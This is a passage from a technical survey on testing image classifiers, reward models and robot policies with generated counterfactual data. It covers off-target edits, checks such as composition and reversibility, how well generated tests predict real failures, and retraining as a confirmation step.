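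Wiles and colleagues also retested the flies and crayfish on new images. In ten new runs for each prompt, the network mistook 0.58% of the flies on flowers for bees, and none of the flies from the plain prompt. The difference was significant (p = 0.00015), as was the one for crayfish in nets. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a search method for failures of AI agents, includes a similar step in the search itself. It checks that each new test is valid, then runs the same agent on it to see whether the error recurs. Adaptive searches need a final check of this kind even if they test themselves along the way, because an agent that can try ten conclusions and keep the best has ten chances to get a good result by luck.

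Confirmation guards against false alarms, but the search can still miss failures in groups that looked fine. A group with no errors in 16 images could have a true error rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. Wiles and colleagues state that their method can show that failures exist but not that there are none.

New images from the same generator will also repeat its faults. If a prompt regularly produces something other than a minivan, the classifier will be counted as wrong on every new sample because the expected label is wrong. *FailureAtlas* (2025) searches for such faults in image generators, starting with single objects and adding attributes layer by layer, and could show a tester which combinations to avoid. In milder cases, the image contains a minivan but doesn't match the rest of the prompt. One of the worst prompts for "police van" asked for a minivan in front of a "lightning house",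 but Stable Diffusion mostly drew a well-lit scene with no lightning. Generating a thousand more images would confirm the classifier's error, but the tester would still wrongly attribute it to lightning.

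## Checking that only the intended factor changed

In the lightning example, the requested change was missing from most of the images. A generator can also make the requested change and add others, called off-target changes. If an off-target change causes the target model to fail, the tester will blame the wrong factor. An off-target change can also hide a real weakness. For example, a prompt for fog might also produce larger objects, which are easier to recognise and could offset the effect of the fog.

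### Plates in the grass

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe a false diagnosis of this kind. They tested whether a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet could recognise plates in grass. When they gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", the network classified only 2% of the resulting images correctly. A tester who relied on this result alone would have wrongly concluded that grass backgrounds severely reduce the network's accuracy on plates.

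However, the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, and almost all of the generated plates were empty. They were empty even when the prompt was just "a photo of a plate". Vendrow and colleagues therefore generated plates that looked more like the ones in ImageNet and repeated the test:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, in the grass | 2% |
| Matched to ImageNet, no setting requested | 90% |
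| Matched to ImageNet, in the grass | 75% |
| Matched to ImageNet, empty | 6% |

On the matched images, grass lowered accuracy by 15 points and an empty plate lowered it by 84. To confirm this, the researchers photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and ran the network on the photographs. These photographs can support the diagnosis but are too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

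Generating plates with no setting in the prompt would have revealed the problem with the first set of images. The network's accuracy on the Stable Diffusion plates was low whatever setting the prompt specified, so this control would have shown that the network also failed without grass. The control could not have measured the 15-point effect of grass, because the network already missed nearly every plate and its accuracy could not fall much further.

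To match the plates to ImageNet, Vendrow and colleagues used Textual Inversion, a method that teaches a generator a new word. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a vector before it generates anything. The researchers made up a word for each ImageNet class and found a vector for it as follows:

1. Pair the training images of the class with prompts such as "a photo of a S", where S is the new word.
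2. Add noise to an image and have the diffusion model predict the noise, given the prompt.
3. Adjust the vector for S to reduce the prediction error, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
4. Repeat for 3,000 steps, then use S in new prompts, such as "a photo of a S in the grass".

The new word for "plate" stands for plates as they appear in ImageNet, including the food on them. The method also works for objects that are hard to describe, such as a particular breed of dog. But the word may also pick up other regularities in the class. If most ImageNet plates are on tables, for example, the word's vector may partly encode a table, which would make it harder to generate a plate in the grass.

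### Reconstructions, filters and reviewers

The reconstruction control that Prabhu and colleagues used can reveal general damage to the images, such as blurring, but not changes that appear only when the generator makes an edit. Vendrow and colleagues instead filtered the generated images. They used CLIP to compare each image with a caption for the object, such as "a photo of a plate", and a caption for the change, such as "a photo in the grass", and discarded images that were not similar enough to both. They set the object threshold so that 80% of real validation images of the class would pass. For the change threshold, they inspected images at several levels of similarity and chose the lowest level at which every inspected image showed the change. The share of images that passed was 92.6% with no change requested, 80.3% for grass, 48.3% for rain and 29.9% for prompts that added a person.

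These filters check only what the captions mention. An empty plate in the grass fits both captions, so it would probably pass. Filtering can also leave too few images of some classes. Vendrow and colleagues left out classes with fewer than five remaining images and compared accuracy before and after the change on the same classes. This makes the comparison fairer, but it omits those classes, which may include the most unusual combinations.

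People can also check the images. Vendrow and colleagues showed crowd workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select the ones that contained a given object or showed a given change. The workers selected the generated images more often than images from a Bing search, and filtering raised the selection rate further. But the workers were checking for much the same things as the filters, and someone looking for plates will select an empty plate. To find off-target changes, reviewers need a more open question, such as what else differs between the original and edited images. Prabhu and colleagues came closer to this by having raters score the quality of each edit.

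### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, base their checks on properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Let T(x, a, b) be the image that a generator returns when it changes an image x with attributes a to have attributes b. Here a and b list all the recorded attributes, including those that should stay the same. There are three requirements:

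- Composition: T(x, a, a) = x. If no attribute changes, the image should stay the same.
- Effectiveness: the attributes of T(x, a, b) are b. The requested attributes should change and the other recorded attributes should not.
- Reversibility: T(T(x, a, b), b, a) = x. Changing the attributes and then changing them back should restore the original.

The reconstruction control is a test of composition. Monteiro and colleagues measure composition and reversibility by the pixel distance between the original image and the result, so lower scores are better. To measure effectiveness, they train a separate model to predict each attribute from the image.

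In this form, reversibility applies only if an image and its attributes determine everything else about the scene. If a tester removes the food from a plate and then asks for food again, even a perfect generator could produce a different meal, because the image of the empty plate doesn't show what food was there. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether this condition holds for real images.

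A generator can meet some of the requirements and still be useless. Monteiro and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits. One generator always returned the original image, so it had perfect scores for composition and reversibility, but it showed the requested digit only 10.5% of the time. Another did not use the original and drew a new image from the attributes. It produced the requested digit 97.1% of the time, but its composition distance was 19.0. A variational autoencoder that used both the image and the attributes produced the requested digit 98.7% of the time, with a distance of 6.0. After ten rounds with no change requested, its distance rose to 17.4, nearly as high as that of the generator that drew a new image. Repeating the test therefore reveals damage that is hard to see after one round.

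Improving one score can also worsen another. Monteiro and colleagues varied how much of the original face photograph the generator retained. Retaining less raised effectiveness for smiling from 0.85 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but worsened the composition distance from 3.7 to 20.9. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore warns that these scores can't establish which generator is best unless one is clearly better on all three.

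*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a stricter test for changes to several attributes, which is to make the changes in different orders, or all at once, and check whether the final image is the same. If making a car red and then adding snow gives a different car from adding the snow first, at least one of the edits has affected something other than its intended attribute.

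The models that check effectiveness can be confounded too. Monteiro and colleagues trained them on images in which a digit's colour depended almost entirely on which digit it was. Accuracy at recognising digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, and the average error for hue rose from 1.4% to 6.3% of the full range. Resampling the training images to make digit and hue independent recovered some of the lost performance. Even the confounded models ranked the generators in nearly the same order as unconfounded ones did.

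The effectiveness test also covers only recorded attributes. If nobody has recorded whether plates contain food, an edit that adds grass and removes the food can pass. The reversibility test might catch this edit, because changing the background back would probably not restore the food. The tester would see that the original and final images differ, but would still have to work out why the difference matters.

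### Rewriting a text twice

Language models make off-target changes too. When GPT-4o rewrites a text, it tends to correct typos and tidy the formatting, even when instructed to change nothing else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how an attribute affects a reward model's score, and allows for these off-target changes by rewriting each text twice.

If a text has the attribute, GPT-4o first removes it and then rewrites the result to restore it. The estimated effect for that text is

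R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite),

where R is the reward model's score. For a text without the attribute, GPT-4o adds it and then removes it, and the subtraction goes the other way round. Either way, both texts in the comparison are GPT-4o's work, so its usual corrections should appear in both and cancel out. Arcuschin and colleagues relied on the same idea when they had one model write both versions of each CV.

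Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change a review's score. They added typing errors only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening "It", the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

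The researchers then varied how many words had typing errors. As the number rose, comparing the original reviews with and without an initial vowel became less accurate, and so did comparing each original with one rewrite. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. They also tested how length affects a sentiment classifier while making long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The estimate from two rewrites again stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite gradually fell.

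Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. Off-target changes must follow the same distribution whether GPT-4o is adding the attribute or removing it. They must also shift the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the attribute. If GPT-4o corrected typing errors more often when making a text positive than when making it negative, the corrections would not fully cancel.

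Both assumptions are doubtful for length, because making a text longer usually adds information and making it shorter removes some. In one of their examples, a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and its shortened version of that scored 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer version gives an effect of 0.04, while comparing the two rewrites gives about 0.01. Some of the gap between these estimates probably comes from tidier formatting, which both rewrites share. But the shortened version also kept some of the added explanation, so the two rewrites may have differed less in length than the original and the longer version did.

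This matters because Reber and colleagues' most surprising result concerns length. They found that length affected several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that much of the reported preference for long answers may come from flawed evaluations. Fein and colleagues still found this preference in 2026, so it is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. Reber and colleagues also examined a reward model designed to reduce several biases, including length bias. It had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and may have started to penalise complexity.

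Rewriting twice doesn't help if the attribute makes little sense for the text. One text in Reber and colleagues' data was a question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes so that they were "always the same size". After GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative, the phrase had become "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites. Apart from that reading, the method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

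### What filtering can't repair

A filter can only choose among the images a generator produces, so it can't separate two factors that always change together in those images. Monteiro and colleagues show how training data can cause factors to change together. They gave each digit its own narrow range of colours, then trained a variational autoencoder on the images. When they changed the digit and tried to keep the hue fixed, the hue was off by an average of 10.7% of the full range. The error was 1.3% for a generator trained on digits with random colours.

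Resampling the training images lowered the error only to 6.4%, because some combinations were missing. When the researchers gave 1% of the digits random colours, resampling lowered the error to 2.3%. A few exceptions in the training data can therefore make a large difference, but someone using a public image generator usually can't add them.

Generators can also add stereotyped details, as when changing "woman" to "lifeguard" altered the person's apparent gender. Correlations in the training data are one likely cause. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, identify another in the way diffusion models follow instructions. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the image once with the requested attributes (c) and once without them (u). It then uses

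u + ω(c − u),

where ω is the guidance weight. A weight above 1 exaggerates the difference that the attributes make, which usually produces a clearer edit. But the attributes include those that should stay the same, so the model exaggerates them as well. When Xia and colleagues asked for a smile, strong guidance also made one person look older and gave them glasses. In mammograms, changing the density of the breast tissue also added circular skin markers.

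Their remedy is to use one guidance weight for the attributes that should change and another for those that should not. They tested it on chest X-rays by changing the recorded sex and measuring how easily a classifier could then identify each attribute. With ordinary guidance, the score for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 10.7 points. With separate weights, that score rose by 0.6, while the score for sex rose by 7.6. The method needs a list of labelled attributes and a decision about which ones the edit should affect, and an ordinary text prompt provides neither.

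Some factors rarely appear in generated images. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave the captions of 10,000 web images to four older generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then described each real and generated image using a few of 32,000 visual concepts that a network had learned without labels. They compared each concept's strength in the real and generated images on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no difference. They called a concept suppressed if it scored below 0.1 and exaggerated if above 0.9.

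The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have the largest differences. The list may be incomplete, because the method can't detect a concept that its image features don't capture.

Testers can repeat a test with another generator, but the choice matters. Scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for version 2.1, but at only 0.41 with those for PixArt and 0.46 with those for Kandinsky. Agreement between the two versions of Stable Diffusion is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between Stable Diffusion and PixArt. Comparing generators also can't reveal faults that they all share. All four failed to reproduce the white space on documents, and all drew unusually dark shadows under animals. On images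 from any of them, a classifier that used such shadows to recognise animals could look more reliable than it really is.

Newer generators still have trouble with scenes that contradict what they have learned. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested 14 generators on 1,092 scenarios. Each scenario had one prompt that followed the ordinary laws of the world, one that changed a law and described the visible result, and one that changed the law but left the generator to work out the result. These are some of the average scores from 0 to 1, with the vision-language model Gemini-3-Pro as the judge:

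| Generator | Ordinary law | Changed law, result described | Changed law, result not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

All 14 generators scored lower when the law changed, and a second judge, Qwen3-VL, gave the same overall result. Some of the drop comes from the scoring rules, because Lei and colleagues gave a generator zero for both changed versions of a scenario if it scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version. This penalises weaker generators twice.

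Another experiment by Lei and colleagues is closer to what most testers need, which is an unusual scene rather than a different law of nature. They had ten open generators combine 113 pairs of concepts that rarely appear together. The generators scored 0.80 to 0.90 on these pairs and 0.92 to 0.99 on common ones. They can therefore produce many unusual combinations, but a tester still has to check each image.

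Rewording a prompt sometimes helps. In prompts that changed a law and described the result, Lei and colleagues replaced the names of key objects or attributes with descriptions. Scores rose for all ten generators, by 0.01 to 0.09. The largest gain was for FLUX.2-dev, from 0.42 to 0.51 with Qwen3-VL as the judge. This fits the idea that a familiar name makes the generator more likely to show the object as it usually looks, though the small gains suggest that names are only part of the problem. If rewording doesn't produce the scene, the tester will have to render or photograph it.

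## Whether generated tests predict failures on real data

Even when a generator changes only the intended factor, a target model may respond differently to generated images than to real ones. For example, ConvNeXt-B misclassified minivans as snowplows far more often in real photographs than in the matching generated images. To check how far a generated test can be trusted, researchers also change the real conditions, for instance by testing a classifier on images from another scanner. They then compare the real change in performance with the change predicted from the generated images.

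### Scanners and recorded sex

Stammel and colleagues made this comparison for medical images, using the deep structural causal model described earlier to change the scanner type or recorded sex in an existing X-ray. They trained each pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from only one make of scanner (Philips or IDC) or from patients of only one recorded sex. They then tested it on three sets of images:

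- held-out images from the group it had trained on
- generated images, altered to look as if they came from the other group
- real images from the other group

The real images came from different patients than the held-out images, so a difference in age or health could have been mistaken for an effect of the scanner. To limit this, the researchers matched the real images to the held-out ones by age group and pneumonia status. They also made the generated set the same size as the real one.

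The baseline was five simple alterations of the held-out images: blur and changes in gamma, contrast, brightness and sharpness. Testers often use such alterations because they don't require a generator.

Each experiment had 18 classifiers, from three network designs, three random seeds and two training groups, but an experiment that changed scanner and sex together had 36. Stammel and colleagues also trained nine classifiers to rate breast density on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on mammograms from three other scanners, which gave 27 comparisons.

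The table gives two measures of agreement between predicted and real changes in performance. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of results that the predicted and real changes put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Change | Pearson, generated images | Pearson, best simple alteration | Kendall, generated images | Right direction |
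|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | 96% |

The generated images were clearly the better guide, but the 0.93 correlation for scanners is weaker evidence than it seems. Classifiers got worse when they moved to Philips images and better when they moved to IDC images, so the results form two groups of points that lie far apart. Such groups produce a high Pearson correlation even if the order within each is random. Of the 153 pairs of points, 81 have one from each group. If the generated test ordered all of those correctly and did no better than chance on the rest, Kendall's tau would be 81/153, or 0.53, and the reported value is 0.49. The test therefore predicted which change of scanner would do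 harm, but a hospital probably couldn't have used it to choose which of the nine classifiers would perform best after the change.

The other chest X-ray experiments did give some information about individual classifiers. By the same reasoning, differences between groups could explain a tau of at most 0.53 for recorded sex and 0.77 for both changes together, but the reported values are higher.

Predicted changes can also correlate highly with the real ones and still be the wrong size. For classifiers moved to Philips images, predictions from generated images were off by 0.017 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best simple alteration was off by 0.041. For those moved to IDC images, blur did about as well as the generator (0.031 against 0.032). On mammograms from the Senograph 2000D scanner, the generated images understated the drop in performance, with an average error of 0.031,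 and a simple change of gamma was hardly worse at 0.033.

The comparison also favoured the generator because it had trained on images from the target groups, though without their diagnoses and without images from the test patients. The results therefore apply to a hospital that has images from the new scanner but lacks the labels needed to test the model on them. The simple alterations used no information about the new scanner and had one fixed strength. A brightness and contrast adjustment fitted to the new scanner's images would be a fairer baseline, and would show how much of the generator's advantage depends on the causal model.

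The results for the 18 classifiers are not independent, because the classifiers share designs, training procedures and test images. Stammel and colleagues give no p-values for this reason. One of the real test sets had only 54 images with pneumonia. If those were unusually easy cases, every classifier tested on them would have looked better than it should.

### Robots in edited scenes

A robot policy is harder to check because every real trial takes time and equipment. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict how twelve changes of scene would affect two policies that pick up objects, and then ran more than 500 trials on a real robot. Their method works as follows:

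1. Take camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and edit them to show one change, such as red light or a person near the table. The editor makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. Pass each edited image to the policy and record the policy's internal representation of it, which is a list of numbers.
3. Measure how far this representation is from the most similar ones for ordinary images.
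4. Call the image an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of anomalies among ordinary images equals the policy's usual failure rate.
5. Predict a success rate of 1 minus the share of anomalies.

Both policies normally succeeded about 65% of the time, so the threshold marks about 35% of ordinary images as anomalies. If it marked 80% of the images edited to show a change, the predicted success rate would be 20%. The method assumes that a policy fails more often on unfamiliar scenes, and it doesn't simulate the robot's movement.

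The predicted order of the twelve changes correlated with the real order at 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. Some effects were hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres lowered one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

The predicted success rates were off by 0.10 on average for the first policy and 0.19 for the second. Majumdar and colleagues say errors of this size are roughly what noise would produce, since they ran only about 20 trials per change. That seems right for the first policy, because random variation in the trials and in the sample of edited images would produce an average error of about 0.1 even if the method were perfect. The second policy's error is about twice that, so some of it probably comes from the method.

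To check whether the editing caused the errors, the researchers repeated the predictions with real camera images of the changed scenes. The correlations were 0.6 and 0.8, and the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21. Real images therefore did not clearly improve the predictions, although there were only about 20 per change, compared with 100 edited ones. The main weakness may be the assumption that unfamiliar scenes lead to failure. The edits were also flawed, since changing the colour of the light left the shadows unchanged, and an added object could look different in the overhead and wrist camera images. The method cannot predict the effect of a change that no camera shows, such as a heavier object.

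A later system, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), simulates the whole episode. The team edited the first image of a scene and then ran the policy inside a video model, which predicted what the robot's four cameras would show over the next eight seconds. People judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. The team also built real copies of the edited scenes.

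The video model predicted that the best policy would be affected least by extra objects on the table, more by a new background, and most by an unfamiliar object to pick up. Tests on the real robot confirmed this ranking. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86, but a correlation over only four kinds of change is weak evidence by itself. The videos also suggested that the policy failed with unfamiliar objects because it reached for the wrong object. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana.

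The predicted success rates in that study were too low, but other video models can overestimate success. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), the model underrated policies when their actions resembled those in its training data and overrated them when their actions were unfamiliar, though it still ranked the policies correctly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that the video models it used for comparison often overestimated success, and it identifies contact between robot and object as one situation where video models' predictions are too optimistic. Overestimating success is the more dangerous error for a tester looking for failures, because it hides them.

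### Agreement without a guarantee

Results on generated tests may agree well with results on real data for one set of models but not for the next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may be inaccurate for one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, show how much a classifier's performance on generated and real images can differ. If the generator never produces some kinds of real images, a sufficiently flexible classifier can give the best possible answers wherever generated images occur and the worst possible answers on the real images of those kinds. No test on generated images can detect this, however many images it uses. This can happen even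 when the generated and real images are very close on average by a standard measure of distance.

They demonstrated the problem with 32,200 images that four recent generators had made as counterparts to real ImageNet photographs. A classifier built for the purpose had an error rate of at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. Such a classifier would not arise by accident, and across a varied collection of networks trained in the ordinary way, errors on generated and real images were positively correlated. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it gives little indication of how large the discrepancy usually is, which can only be measured with real data.

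### Retraining as a second test

Testers can also check a diagnosis by retraining the model to correct the suspected weakness. If a classifier misidentifies cows on sand because of the sand, training it on cows on many kinds of ground should reduce these errors on real photographs.

This works as a test only if the new training images vary the right thing. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give a condition for altered images to stand in for an intervention. They divide the features behind an image into h_d, which come from the setting, and h_y, which come from the label. If g turns these features into an image, the alteration must satisfy

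alter(g(h_d, h_y)) = g(do(h_d), h_y).

Editing a photograph must give the same result as changing the scene and then photographing it. Recolouring the grass under a cow might meet this condition, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down doesn't, because it becomes a 9.

Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no way to confirm that an alteration changes every feature of the setting and none of the features of the label. They argue that it may still help if it weakens the misleading association more than it damages useful information. This is encouraging for training a classifier, but it complicates testing a diagnosis, because accuracy can improve even when the alteration does not meet these conditions.

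Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, added generated images to the ImageNet training set. They steered BigGAN so that properties such as viewpoint and background varied in the same way for every class, which should stop those properties from predicting the label. They tested the resulting networks on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs taken so that objects don't appear in their usual settings and from their usual angles. These are the accuracies in per cent:

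| Change to the training data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary BigGAN images added | 20.6 | 33.2 |
| Mixup (blends of two training images) | 19.1 | 34.3 |
| Steered BigGAN images added | 22.1 | 34.5 |

The ResNet-18 results support the idea that steering matters, since ordinary BigGAN images gave almost no benefit. The ResNet-152 results are harder to interpret because Mao and colleagues trained every version except the first for another 40 passes through the data. The steered images seem to add 4.5 points, but Mixup, which isn't designed to vary the viewpoint or the background, gained 4.3 points. Steering added 1.3 points over ordinary BigGAN images, which had the same extra training.

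The steered images also made ResNet-18 more robust to corrupted photographs. Its error score, on a scale where an older network scores 100, fell from 87.2 to 74.7. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned what really determines the label. However, the error fell far more for pixelated images (from 85.5 to 59.8) than for foggy ones (from 80.0 to 77.5), perhaps because the steering also changed textures and fine detail. Neither corruption changes the viewpoint or background, so the gain can't confirm that those had been the network's weakness.

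Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024) ran a broader study with Stable Diffusion in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*. They tested interventional data augmentation, their term for adding training images in which the setting has been changed on purpose. They used four image collections, each divided into distinct styles or settings, such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. They trained a ResNet-50 on images in one style, together with versions of those images edited to match other styles, and tested it on the styles it hadn't trained on. Average accuracy was 54.8% without augmentation, 55.9% with the best of ten other kinds of augmentation, and 61.0% with the edited images.

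### Why an improvement is weak evidence

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that such a gain is weak evidence about its cause. On the PACS image collection, they left out the edits that imitated the style being tested. For example, a network to be tested on sketches trained on images edited to look like cartoons and paintings, but not sketches. Average accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 76.4% when they included the tested style and 62.0% with no edited images. For networks whose original training images were sketches, leaving out the tested style raised accuracy from 73.8% to 80.6%.

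Yuan and colleagues conclude that a developer doesn't need to know the new conditions in advance. For the same reason, if a tester diagnosed a weakness to sketches, added edited sketches to the training data and saw accuracy rise by 14 points, the rise would show almost nothing about whether the diagnosis was right, because other styles would have worked as well.

Majumdar and colleagues saw something similar on the robot. They collected about an hour of real demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. Retraining one policy on these demonstrations and its old data made it two to seven times as successful in those conditions. It also became two to five times as successful under other colours of light and background, for which they had collected no demonstrations, and it improved in ordinary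 conditions. The policy may have learned to ignore colour in general, or it may have benefited from more demonstrations and training.

A retraining experiment therefore needs a control that receives everything except the variation in the suspected factor. Suppose a classifier recognises 70% of cows on sand in real photographs, and a developer raises this to 80% by adding 10,000 generated images of cows on sand to its training data. A second copy, trained for equally long with 10,000 images of cows on grass from the same generator, reaches 77% on the same photographs. Only 3 of the 10 points are due to the sand. The developer should train both versions several times, because copies that differ only in their random seed can differ by more than 3 points on unfamiliar data.

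The control doesn't help if the images used for retraining have the same flaw as the images that led to the diagnosis. Suppose a prompt for sand also tends to produce distant cows, and the distance caused the model's errors. Training on those images will still reduce the errors on real beaches, where cows also tend to be far away, so the retraining would seem to confirm that sand caused them. Testing on real photographs of near cows on sand and distant cows on grass would reveal the mistake.

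Measures aimed at one kind of dependence are more informative than overall accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also tested how much classifiers relied on backgrounds, textures, and the link between hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities. The other kinds of augmentation helped mostly when they happened to disturb the property being tested. PixMix, which mixes images with fractal patterns, left a classifier more reliant on the link between hair colour and gender than plain training did. Editing images to break each link reduced the reliance in all three cases.

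It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from generating images rather than retrieving real ones. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that real images retrieved from the generator's own training data trained significantly better classifiers than generated images did. Earlier studies had often compared generated images chosen to suit the task with real images that were not. Yuan and colleagues found more mixed results. Retrieved images beat every generative method on one of their four collections and nearly matched the best on PACS, but they did worse on the other two and were mostly worse at breaking misleading links. Retrieved photographs will usually contain such links too, such as the one between hair colour and gender.

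*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 further trained on equal parts generated and ImageNet images did better than the original network on a real test set with changed conditions, and lost little on ImageNet. But the original network had no further training, so this result has the same weakness as the one for ResNet-152.

### When retraining fails

The diagnosis may be right even if retraining on generated images doesn't improve the model, because the images may be too poor to learn from. In *Beyond Real Data* (2025), adding generated images to a benchmark of small images raised accuracy when the generator matched the real data closely. With less faithful generators, adding more images helped little further or lowered accuracy.

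Generated images can look good and still make poor training data. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) studied distilled generators, which produce an image in a few steps instead of many. They trained a ResNet-50 only on images from one such generator, FLUX.2-klein, with 500 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes. It classified 17.1% of real photographs correctly. They then adjusted the generator's first step to restore some of the variety that distillation had removed. A classifier trained the same way, on images made from the same prompts, reached 43.8%. Making more images with the unadjusted generator hardly helped.

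A tester who used the unadjusted generator to vary the ground under cows might well see no benefit and wrongly conclude that the ground didn't matter. The tester could first check whether the generator is good enough by training a classifier on its ordinary images and testing the classifier on real photographs, as Bartkowiak and colleagues did.

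## Finding factors in a generator's latent space

Most of the tests described so far need a person or a language model to describe a factor in words before anyone can change it. Testers can also look for factors among an image generator's latent variables, the numbers from which it produces each image. If z is a list of these numbers, a tester can choose another list v, called a latent direction, and generate images from z + αv that change gradually as α increases. In a face generator, one direction might turn the head and another might dim the light.

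Methods that use latent directions mostly follow the same steps:

1. Train a generator on images like those the target model handles, or take an existing one.
2. Find a set of directions in its latent space.
3. Generate images at several points along each direction.
4. Run the target model on these images and rank the directions by how much its output changes.
5. Show a person the images for the highest-ranked directions and ask what changes.

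Nobody has to name a factor until the last step, so the search can find properties that nobody had thought of, but only if they varied in the generator's training images.

### Ten codes for traffic signs and faces

Paul and Burlina trained a GAN whose input included ten extra numbers, called codes. An auxiliary network predicted the codes from each generated image, and training penalised the generator when the predictions were poor. This pushes the generator to give every code a visible effect, but a code that is easy to recover can still change several properties at once. The generator also took the class label as input, so that the codes would vary something other than the class.

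They tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one that recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign and one that classified celebrities by age. For each code, they generated images with the code's value spread evenly from −2 to 2 and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten bins. The traffic-sign classifier's largest gap was 22.9 points, from 65.8% in the worst bin to 88.7% in the best, for a code that seemed to change the size of the signs. The next most influential code seemed to change the lighting. For the face classifier, the two most influential codes seemed to change lighting and skin colour.

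For each of these four codes, Paul and Burlina then retrained the classifier in three ways:

- Extra images: they added generated images in which the code varied evenly.
- Adversary: they trained a second network to predict the code from the classifier's internal representation, and trained the classifier to make that prediction fail.
- Consistency: they generated pairs of images that differed only in the code, and penalised the classifier for giving the two images different probabilities.

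These are the accuracy gaps on generated images, in points:

| Apparent factor | Original | Extra images | Adversary | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign size | 22.93 | 4.12 | 10.84 | 34.85 |
| Sign lighting | 18.46 | 2.81 | 4.45 | 15.65 |
| Face lighting | 8.77 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 7.86 |
| Skin colour | 7.20 | 1.05 | 3.99 | 2.12 |

The gap shrank for 11 of the 12 retrained classifiers, though a smaller gap is not always an improvement. Consistency training cut the gap for skin colour to 2.1 points mainly by lowering accuracy in the best bin from 77.3% to 71.6%. Accuracy in the worst bin also fell slightly.

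The researchers then tested the same classifiers on real photographs, using properties they could measure: the area of the sign, the average brightness of the image, and an estimate of skin colour that divided the faces into two groups. These are the gaps on real images:

| Measured factor | Original | Extra images | Adversary | Consistency | Best of all codes and methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
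| Sign area | 3.33 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.56 | 1.42 |
| Sign brightness | 2.10 | 3.32 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 1.67 |
| Face brightness | 6.07 | 6.86 | 10.41 | 4.64 | 5.41 |
| Skin colour | 5.27 | 5.32 | 2.86 | 3.96 | 3.07 |

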